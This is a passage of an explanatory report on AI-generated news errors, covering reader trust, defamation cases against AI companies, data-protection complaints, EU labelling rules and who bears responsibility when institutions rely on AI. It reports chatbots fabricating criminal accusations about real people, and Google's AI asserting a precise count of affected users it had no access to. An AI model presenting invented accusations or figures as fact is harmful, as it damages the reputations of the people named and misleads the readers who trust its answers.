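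These explanations are all plausible, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. The Reuters Institute measured what people say, while most of the experiments measured responses to puzzles, products or mock pages. To fill this gap, a study would need to ask people how much they trust AI news and then record what the same people read, check and believe.

### Who gets the blame?

Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a survey for the BBC of 2,000 people in the UK, found that 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern AI. They still hold media brands directly responsible. In the same survey, 43% said they would be more likely to trust the use of AI in news if someone fact-checked the output.

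Blaming a newspaper is reasonable when it uses AI itself, since it chose the tool and published the result. It is much less fair when an outside assistant misstates a story that the newspaper got right. The survey was about AI in media generally, so it doesn't show how readers would divide the blame in that case.

Whether readers blame the outlet probably depends on how they discover the error. Those who open the original article can see that the assistant got it wrong, but few people click through. A reader who learns the truth elsewhere may remember only that the answer cited the BBC or CBC. The outlet's name may also have made the false answer more convincing, since links raise trust even when they don't work.

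An outlet can also lose trust when nobody notices an error. The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that people trust an accurate headline less when a chatbot wrongly tells them it is false. The experiment measured only trust in headlines. But a third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge a source's reliability, so the damage could extend to the outlet.

The outlet can do little about this. It can correct its own stories and tell its readers, but when an assistant gives a false answer, the outlet usually doesn't know what the answer said or who read it. Complaining to the AI company or blocking its software from the site doesn't inform people who have already read the false answer.

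## Who is liable when AI-generated news is false?

A publisher that prints a false AI-written statement about someone is usually liable on the same terms as if a reporter had written it. The law is much less settled when an AI company's product generates the statement for a user. OpenAI won the best-known American case in 2025, but a German court ruled against Google a year later.

### When a publisher prints the statement

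Defamation law protects people and companies against false statements that damage their reputation. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists the elements of a claim in Delaware. The statement must be defamatory, reach a third party who understands it as defamatory, refer to the claimant and cause injury. None of these elements depends on who wrote the statement. Someone who repeats a false statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it, so a newspaper can't defend itself by saying that ChatGPT wrote the statement.

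The fault that a claimant must prove varies more.

| Claim | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|
| United States, public figure | The publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was ("actual malice") |
| United States, private person | In most states, the publisher failed to take reasonable care |
| England and Wales | No fault, but serious harm to reputation; the publisher can defend itself by proving truth or a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest |

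Knowing that a tool sometimes errs is probably not negligence in itself, since every editor also knows that reporters err. What matters is what the publisher did about the risk. A claimant could point out that careful newsrooms compare AI-supplied quotations with the recording, or that the paper's own policy required a check, as the New York Times's did. One classic American test of negligence expects people to take a precaution when:

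cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose looking up a quotation costs $5 of a reporter's time, and one unchecked AI quotation in 1,000 seriously harms someone. Skipping the check is then unreasonable if the harm averages more than $5,000. Courts in libel cases more often ask what careful journalists would do, but they would usually reach the same answer because the check is cheap.

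Many American states excuse a newspaper that reprints a reputable news agency's story without any reason to doubt it. A paper that ran a syndicated supplement, as the Chicago Sun-Times did with its list of nonexistent books, might make a similar argument. That argument would be much harder to make for a chatbot's output. OpenAI warns users in its terms of service, quoted by the think tank AEI, not to treat output as "a sole source of truth" and to evaluate its accuracy. The warning helps OpenAI defend itself in court and counts against a newspaper that ignored it.

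Recklessness is harder to prove. The US Supreme Court held in 1968 that a publisher must actually have had serious doubts about the truth, and that failing to investigate isn't enough. A reporter who invents a quotation knows it is false, but one who copies an invented quotation from ChatGPT may sincerely believe it is real. A public figure could therefore win a case against the first reporter and lose one against the second, even if the words and the damage were identical.

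A publisher that automates everything should not be able to defend itself by arguing that nobody had doubts about an article because nobody read it. The same 1968 ruling allows courts to infer recklessness when a story rests entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, and publishing an unread AI article seems at least as careless.

A judge rejected a similar excuse in March 2026, in a fraud case about Facebook advertisements. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that software had reviewed the ads, so no human had seen the warning signs. The judge replied that Meta had chosen the software and "does not now get to claim it had no idea what was going on". Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, objects that the judge didn't examine when a company "knows" what its software has scanned. That question would matter even more in a libel case brought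 by a public figure, who has to prove the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication.

A good claim is also worth little if the publisher can't pay. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued after his photograph appeared with an article about another broadcaster's trial for alleged sexual misconduct. BNN Breaking, a site that relied heavily on AI, had published the article, and Microsoft's MSN portal had displayed it. BNN has since shut down, but Fanning had also sued Microsoft.

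### Corrections and press regulators

American publishers have no general legal duty to correct an error. Many states encourage corrections by limiting the damages people can recover if they never asked for a correction, or if the publisher made the one they asked for. Several European countries give people a right to have their reply published.

Press regulators can deal with errors that harm no one's reputation. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates most large British newspapers, requires its members to take care over accuracy and to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. Its code makes no exception for AI-generated copy. IPSO can consider complaints about accuracy from people the story doesn't mention. But it covers only publishers that join, and its ordinary complaints process leads to a correction or a published ruling, not compensation.

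The best-known regulatory case about AI copy involved deliberate deception. In April 2023 the German magazine Die Aktuelle advertised the "first interview" with Michael Schumacher, the racing driver who has not appeared in public since a brain injury in 2013. A chatbot had written his answers, which the article disclosed only at the end. The German Press Council reprimanded the magazine, and the publisher dismissed the editor and paid the family €200,000. Rulings on AI errors that editors missed seem to be rare, perhaps because a quick correction usually ends the complaint.

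### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Fred Riehl, an American journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim, according to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026).

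The first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew from experience that ChatGPT produced made-up information, and its training data ended before the lawsuit began. OpenAI pointed out in a court filing that a notice under the text box also warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

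The court's second ground was that Walters hadn't shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters hadn't shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, but he didn't rebut an expert's evidence that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading".

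The third ground was the lack of damage, which Walters conceded. He also couldn't get punitive damages, because he had never asked for a correction or retraction, as the ABA Journal reported.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman considers the case too weak to give much guidance for stronger ones. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and few users know as much about the subject of a false answer as Riehl did. A different claimant could also bring the evidence that Walters lacked. They could show negligence, for example, by proving that a competitor used an affordable safeguard that prevented this type of error.

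Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this kind of lawsuit will fail. Disclaimers arguably deserve some weight because a newspaper vouches for its stories, whereas an AI company tells users to check its answers. But a general warning, like an AI label on a news story, doesn't help anyone tell true answers from false ones. A newspaper couldn't avoid liability by printing a line under its title saying that some stories may be wrong. The warning also doesn't protect the person the answer is about, who never agreed to any terms of service.

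### What if the company already knew?

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over fabricated accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google doesn't contend that the statements were true. Unlike Walters, Starbuck had complained before the outputs in his lawsuit were generated. Google's legal department received his letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the 22 outputs date from 14 August to 17 October.

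Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases, argues that a company can be liable if it learns that its software keeps generating a specific false statement and doesn't take prompt, reasonable steps to stop it. Actual malice would then depend on what Google's staff knew, not on the AI system's "state of mind" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. She found it possible that the letters had identified the same false statements, that they had reached the people responsible for the outputs, and that those people had done nothing. She distinguished Walters because that court had evidence about the disclaimers and the reader, and she did not yet have any. Delaware also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

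The ruling is less of a victory than it sounds because a Delaware claimant at this stage needs only a conceivable case, not the plausible one that federal courts require, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains. Part of the evidence of publication was an answer from Google's AI that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about Starbuck. That number is probably worthless, because a language model doesn't normally have access to records of what other users have seen. Google noted the irony of Starbuck relying on a system he accuses of inventing things, but Adams said she could not assume at this stage that the answer was false.

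### A private company with cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, may have the strongest American case so far. Google's AI Overviews allegedly stated that the state attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, but there was no such lawsuit. Former customers said they had backed out after seeing the claim in Google searches, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. One cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had assured them that the claim was false.

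Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business, so it avoids two of the problems Walters had. But it told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. At $150,000 per contract, it would take about 165 cancellations to lose even $24.7 million in sales, and Wolf River would have to prove that the false statement caused them.

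No court seems to have ruled on whether Google is liable in a suit alleging that its AI libeled a business. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Google had 30 days to move the case after receiving a demand for $24.7 million, but took 87.

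Volokh counted nine libel lawsuits over AI output in American courts by June 2026. The two newest concern AI summaries that allegedly overstated the accusations in real documents, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). Newspapers often face this type of claim, and many American states protect them if their account of an official document is fair and accurate. The same defence could protect an AI company if its summary is faithful, but not if the summary reports an allegation as a conviction.

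### Does American immunity cover generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue Google over a defamatory page in its search results. Whether the law covers text written by Google's own model depends on who "provided" that text.

Volokh argues that immunity doesn't protect an AI company when its system makes an accusation that its sources never made, because the company is at least partly responsible for creating that accusation. Immunity normally still allows the injured person to sue the original author, he adds in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), but a hallucination has no other author to sue.

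The closest test so far is Bouck v. Meta, the Facebook fraud case in which scammers allegedly used a Meta tool to generate text and images for ads promoting worthless shares. In March 2026 the judge refused to apply Section 230 immunity, reasoning that Meta had created the wording even though the scammers had inspired it. On the same day, he upheld the immunity in a similar case in which Meta had only spread the scammers' own ads. In June he dismissed Bouck under federal securities law, so the ruling on generated text is unlikely to be tested on appeal.

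Bouck was about fraud, not defamation, and the judge had to assume that the investors' account was true. Google also didn't raise Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI at this early stage. A model that copies a defamatory sentence word for word from a website would still be a harder case, because someone else wrote the sentence.

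### German courts and AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that associated two local publishing companies with scams and subscription traps. The system had confused them with other companies, and none of the linked pages made that association. The court treated the Overviews as Google's own statements because they presented a new answer in their own words and structure. After the publishers formally warned Google, a search on 10 February 2026 still returned a similar answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

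Google argued, much as OpenAI had done successfully, that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this argument because nothing in the answer suggested it was unreliable, according to Connor, a reporter for Deutsche Welle. The court's view seems more realistic, since readers rarely open cited sources. Google must stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling isn't final.

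The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Walters sought damages and had to prove fault, whereas the Munich publishers sought an order to stop the statements, which German courts can grant without proof of fault. Results in other German cases have varied with the facts. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false statement about how the campaign group Campact is funded. The same month, a Frankfurt court rejected a doctors' association's claim over a medical AI Overview because it did not consider the answer wrong when read as a whole.

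### Complaints under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected or erased. Unlike an American libel claimant, someone who complains under the GDPR doesn't need to prove malice or lost income.

The Austrian advocacy group noyb has used these rules against OpenAI twice. Its first complaint, in April 2024, was about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI said it could block information about him but could not correct the date. The second, in March 2025, was on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. ChatGPT had generated a story falsely saying he had murdered two of his sons, which included his real home town and the correct number of children. There seems to be no published decision on the merits of either complaint.

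Even a successful complaint might not remove the error completely. A model doesn't store a person's date of birth in one place where an engineer can change it, so companies tend to filter the output instead. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a model's output can contain personal data but the model itself does not. On that view, someone could demand a corrected answer but not a change to the model.

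The GDPR protects living people, so neither Wolf River nor the Munich publishers could have relied on it for false statements about their businesses. It is also harder to use against a newspaper, because European countries must make exemptions to protect journalism.

### When must a publisher label AI-written news?

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires publishers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendment that postponed the Act's rules for courts does not appear to have changed that date. Large companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

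Most established newspapers could probably claim the exemption, since they already have named publishers and require human approval. The article may therefore lead to few new labels, which would at least spare publishers the loss of trust that labels cause. It will probably mainly affect sites that publish AI text without an editor. A label doesn't protect a publisher against a libel claim.

The Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be. If opening a draft and pressing "approve" were enough, the exemption would cover text that nobody had checked. The first draft of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, proposed that publishers record who held editorial responsibility, how they organised the review, and when someone approved the text. These records would show that a review took place, but not whether the reviewer opened any of the sources.

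A better standard would be whether the reviewer had the material and time to find a serious error. The review of the Liberty Times transcript would fail if the editor had only the text, not the recording. At Quartz, where one writer has about nine minutes per story, it would be hard to show that anyone had checked every fact. But the Sacramento Bee's reporters did review their paper's AI rewrite, and a reasonable review can still miss something. The exemption should therefore depend on the quality of the review process, and defamation law can deal with the errors that remain.

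### Harms that are hard to bring a claim for

Nobody can sue for defamation over a false statement that doesn't refer to them. When chatbots named the wrong pope or misdescribed American tariffs, readers were misinformed but nobody's reputation suffered. Readers who act on such an error have little protection. In 1991 an American appeal court held that a publisher was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its mushroom guide, because it had no duty to check the author's facts. An AI company may find it harder to use that defence, since its own system wrote the text. New EU product liability rules will cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not damage to reputation or purely financial loss.

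An answer that only one user sees can be defamatory, but the person it describes will rarely hear about it or manage to reproduce it. The AI company may have kept a record, but the person would normally need a lawsuit to obtain it, and it is hard to start one without knowing what the answer said. Even Starbuck, who has a large following, may struggle to identify the two people who approached him about the false statements. If the answer only made one employer hesitate over a job application, suing would probably cost more than the applicant could recover.

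An outlet wrongly named as the source may struggle to bring a defamation claim because the false answer may not criticise it. When Gemini wrongly credited an explanation to CBC News, for example, the answer contained nothing bad about CBC itself. A court might accept that a serious invented story damages the reputation of the outlet credited with it, but in England a company must also show serious financial loss, which one bad answer is unlikely to cause. Data-protection law doesn't help because an outlet isn't a person. The New York Times and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, have both included trademark claims over falsely attributed text in lawsuits against AI companies, but a local paper is unlikely to be able to afford such a lawsuit.

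## Does anyone remain responsible when an institution relies on AI?

Someone harmed by a news story or a court ruling can reasonably demand that the institution explain what happened, correct it, compensate for any loss, and change the practice that caused it. A libel judgment can compensate someone for a damaged reputation, but she may not learn how the false sentence came about, and the newspaper may repeat the mistake. Alexandra Frye, a consultant on responsible AI, proposes similar duties for businesses in *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025).

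Institutions often meet one demand of accountability but not the others. The Liberty Times corrected its story about an invented confrontation without explaining it, whereas Taiwan's Central News Agency publishes "correction dispatches" about its own inaccuracies, according to Lingua Sinica. Judge Wingate changed his chambers' procedures but admitted the use of AI only when a senator asked, and judicial immunity protects him from paying damages.

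In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars in compensation after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It did not order Air Canada to change the chatbot.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

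The best-known argument that AI can leave nobody responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that it is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what to expect. If she uses it as specified, she accepts responsibility for the results, and if the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

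A machine that learns breaks this arrangement because its behaviour depends on its training and experience rather than on written instructions. Matthias imagines a lift that has learned a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and no operator told the lift to do it. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, so it must either blame people unjustly or find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

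His argument fits language models only partly. He emphasizes machines that keep learning while in use, but a language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed until its developer releases a new version. His point about opacity does apply, because nobody can read a neural network's knowledge directly, so neither the developer nor the lawyer using the model can predict which citation will be false.

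Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The examples in the last column apply their distinctions to news and law.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame | An error that gets past every reasonable check |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own actions to each other | A reporter who can't say where a sentence came from |
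| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its decisions to citizens | A court that relies on a company's secret scoring method |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | An editor who assumes that the tool's maker has checked its accuracy |

They add that these gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations have long had the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a result that it's hard to hold any one of them to account. One example is the summer reading list of nonexistent books, which passed through a freelancer, a syndication company and two newspapers.

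### Is choosing to use the system enough?

The main reply to Matthias is that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for what follows, even if they have no control at the crucial moment. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver can't control the car during the seizure, but knew of the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, Wood (2024) argues that a human is almost always responsible for the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon.

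This reply works only if the user knew about the risk or should have known. Matthias might object that knowing a system's average error rate isn't enough, because he says a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. That seems too strict, since the driver with epilepsy also knows only a probability, and most people would still hold the driver responsible. Since the Mata case in June 2023, it has been hard for a lawyer to claim that nobody could have foreseen a fabricated citation.

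The case for holding users responsible is weaker when they have no lawyer and have never heard that chatbots invent court cases. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) argues that generative AI does create responsibility gaps, because users have a limited understanding of how the system produces its output and less control over what it does on their behalf. A chatbot's general warning about mistakes only partly makes up for users' limited understanding.

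Frye thinks the company using an AI system usually has decisive control over its goals, safeguards and monitoring, so it isn't clear that there is a responsibility gap. But she overstates the legal support when she says courts found the business responsible in each of her examples. Air Canada lost its case, but the tenant-screening company SafeRent settled, and the judge in the Character.AI case had only rejected a free-speech defence at an early stage.

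### What changes when someone can check the output?

In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify every output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the machines would be unnecessary if an expert were always available to check them. His example is a system for detecting lung cancer cells, which was meant for places with no experienced pathologist.

Newsrooms and law firms have experts who can check an AI system's answers. They still benefit from the system because checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it, as with payment dates in the Los Angeles trial. If someone skips a check they could have made, there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because that person had the knowledge and control he requires.

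A responsibility gap could remain when an error survives a careful review, or when a full check would take as long as the original work, as with finding omissions in a summary of a 300-page deposition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a reply by Simpson and Müller that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that it's unclear whether anyone can set comparable standards of care for AI. In news and law, however, much of the standard already exists, since reporters are expected to compare quotations with the recording and lawyers to read a case before citing it. The reply is therefore stronger for news and law than it would be for self-driving cars.

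The more common difficulty is finding out who is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares this to stepping in chewing gum on the street, when you know somebody dropped it but will never know who. A litigant who doesn't know that a clerk used a chatbot is in a similar position. Better records could solve that problem, but they couldn't make anyone responsible if no one was.

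### The moral crumple zone

Even when several people are responsible, one of them may get all the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had only limited control over fails. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

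One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters, but the press blamed human error.

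Her discussion of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, applies more directly to AI policies. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A newsroom policy that a human must approve all AI copy can similarly make every published error the reviewer's failure, no matter how many drafts the reviewer had to check that day.

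Elish doesn't claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians could not see the malfunction, and the press blamed the computer. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has looked into the wider causes, but the Therac-25 accidents became public only after months of investigation.

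### Were the reporters, clerks and interns scapegoats?

The Sacramento Bee's reporters fit Elish's description most closely. The company chose the AI tool, put their names on its rewrites and made them responsible for reviewing text they hadn't asked for. There are no reports that the company punished them for the error they missed.

Karen Tshuà of the Liberty Times is a less clear case, since her editors also failed to catch the mistake. Hsu Fu, one of the candidates in her story, said of the paper's response, "That takes no responsibility at all". But Tshuà could have listened to the recording before filing. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica was ill, but he too could have checked the quotations against the original.

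The case against calling these people scapegoats is that many of them broke clear and reasonable rules. The New York Times already required its journalists to vet the information they gave to an AI tool. Judge Neals's intern ignored two bans and told nobody. Lawyers know they are responsible for whatever they sign. Comparing a quotation with its source usually takes a few minutes, and excusing people who skip this check would be unfair to colleagues who do it.

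More than one person can be to blame for the same failure. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had fallen asleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship had design flaws. Similarly, in the New Jersey case, the intern was at fault for using ChatGPT, and the judge's chambers were at fault for publishing the opinion without any review.

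The courts did better than the Liberty Times at keeping responsibility with the person in charge. The two judges' letters described the intern and the clerk without naming them, and it was Wingate who lost the Mississippi case. In ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*, former federal judge Shira Scheindlin says that most judges have clerks write first drafts, but "the judge is responsible for the final opinion".

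### The people who set the deadlines

Matthias writes that human supervision is sometimes impossible "for economic reasons". In a newsroom or law firm, this usually means a manager has decided not to pay for it. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that drafting news with AI is an institutional choice, and that an institution shares responsibility if it lets AI output into important work without a way to verify it.

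A manager can test whether a quota leaves room for checking:

stories per day × (minutes to produce one + minutes to check one) ≤ minutes in the working day

If a proper check takes 20 minutes, checking the 52 articles that Quartz published under one writer's name in a day would take more than 17 hours. An employer that accepts this output should expect errors, whatever its accuracy policy. The Washington Post's managers had even clearer warning, because their testers had failed most of the podcast scripts before the launch.

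Courts don't always hold the institution responsible. In Johnson v. Dunn (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama considered two motions from the law firm Butler Snow that contained citations fabricated by ChatGPT. She reprimanded three lawyers, including a senior lawyer who had not checked the citations himself, and removed them from the case. She did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and required approval to use it.

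The judge's approach gives firms a reason to adopt good policies, and it held a supervisor responsible as well as the person who typed the prompt. But a firm could write a sensible policy and then give its lawyers too much work to follow it. To decide whether a firm acted reasonably, a court should also ask how much time its lawyers had and whether anyone checked that they followed the policy.

### What the vendors promise

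AI companies' standard terms place most of the risk on the user. From December 2024, OpenAI's terms for individual American users included a warning not to rely on output "as a substitute for professional advice" and limited the company's total liability to $100 or whatever the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Under these terms, a lawyer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if she proved that OpenAI was at fault for a citation that cost her a $5,000 fine. Microsoft's 2023 terms for Bing's chatbot went further and described the service as "for entertainment purposes".

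Some disclaimer is reasonable, since a vendor can't know whether someone will use an answer in a school essay or a murder appeal. But vendors know more than their customers about how the system fails. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant says the organisation using the system is primarily responsible for matching it to the task. The same participant says developers have a duty to communicate clearly what their models can do, and are failing to do so. A buyer with only a general warning can't easily decide how much checking to pay for.

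Large business customers get better terms, mainly on copyright. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI offered certain paying customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them against claims that AI output infringed copyright. Microsoft's applies only if the customer used the product's built-in safeguards. No major vendor seems to offer a similar standard indemnity for false statements.

The economics help explain why. A vendor would need to charge at least:

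documents per year × share that lead to a claim × average cost of a claim

If a newspaper publishes 10,000 AI-assisted stories a year and faces one claim per 5,000 stories, at an average of $50,000 per claim, the claims would cost $100,000 a year. The vendor can't see how carefully the newspaper checks its copy, and a newspaper with full cover would have less reason to check.

A narrower promise is more realistic. A legal publisher controls its own database, so it could guarantee that every case its tool cites exists and that every quotation matches the text. The Los Angeles assistant already ensured that quotations matched by copying them from the file. A buyer could also ask for test results on its own kind of documents, notice before the vendor changes the model, access to logs after an error, and a liability limit well above the subscription price. A national newspaper group or a court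 system has the bargaining power to get some of these terms, but a solo lawyer generally has to accept the standard ones.

Legislation could help people who have no contract with the vendor. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and made it easier in some cases to prove that a company's fault caused the harm. But the Commission has withdrawn the proposal, as AIhub notes.

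### Which measures would help?

| Measure | Demand it mainly serves | Use in news and law so far |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsible officer | Explanation | Long established for newspapers, but not specifically for AI |
| Records of AI use | Explanation and correction | Rare and mostly voluntary |
| Published error rates | Change | No newsroom or court seems to publish them routinely |
| Audits by sampling | Correction and change | A few one-off studies |
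| Vendor indemnity | Compensation | Copyright claims, not false statements |

Germany's press laws require periodicals to name a responsible editor whom the authorities can prosecute. In imperial Germany, some newspapers got round an earlier version of this rule by hiring a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor". He was a deliberate moral crumple zone, whose main job was to go to prison in place of the people who really ran the paper. An AI officer without the power to withdraw a tool or give reviewers more time could also end up taking the blame for other people's decisions.

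American federal agencies have had to appoint chief AI officers since 2024, but the requirement doesn't cover the courts. There seems to be no good evidence on whether the appointments have reduced errors.

Records let people find out what happened, as the printed ChatGPT exchange did in the Colombian case. Since January 2026, California has required police forces that write reports with AI to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. A defence lawyer can then compare the two, although it's too early to know how much difference this makes. A newsroom could similarly keep the prompt, the output and the reviewer's name, with extra protection for confidential sources.

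A record is useful only if someone acts on it. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) proposes a format for documenting the evidence behind AI output, but notes that the institution must still decide which outputs need review, who has the authority to review them and how to investigate a harmful error. If it doesn't make these decisions, the paper says, it has adopted "a record format, not a governance arrangement".

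Auditing a random sample would test whether the reviews work. The auditor should be someone other than the original reviewer and should have the recordings or case files. If she finds no serious errors in n randomly chosen stories, the true error rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about:

3 / n

Finding no errors in 60 stories would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 stories with no errors, or 100 hours of checking at 20 minutes per story. A large newspaper could do that once or twice a year, while small papers might have to share an auditor.

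One-off audits, such as NRC's check of Vandermeersch's newsletter and the review of default judgments in Los Angeles, have already been informative. The Los Angeles review provides a human error rate against which any AI assistant used there can be compared.

In American unemployment insurance, states routinely audit random samples of their decisions to pay or refuse benefits, and the Department of Labor publishes the results. Publishing an error rate doesn't guarantee that it will fall, however. The estimated share of money paid improperly has been above 10% for most of the past decade, partly because claimants give wrong information.

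Newsrooms also have a commercial reason not to publish their error rates. A newspaper that admits to serious errors in 2% of its AI-assisted stories may look worse than a competitor that has never counted its errors. Press regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring all their members to use the same audit method and publish the results at the same time. Court administrators could do the same for courts that use AI to prepare orders, and include human-drafted orders in the sample for comparison.
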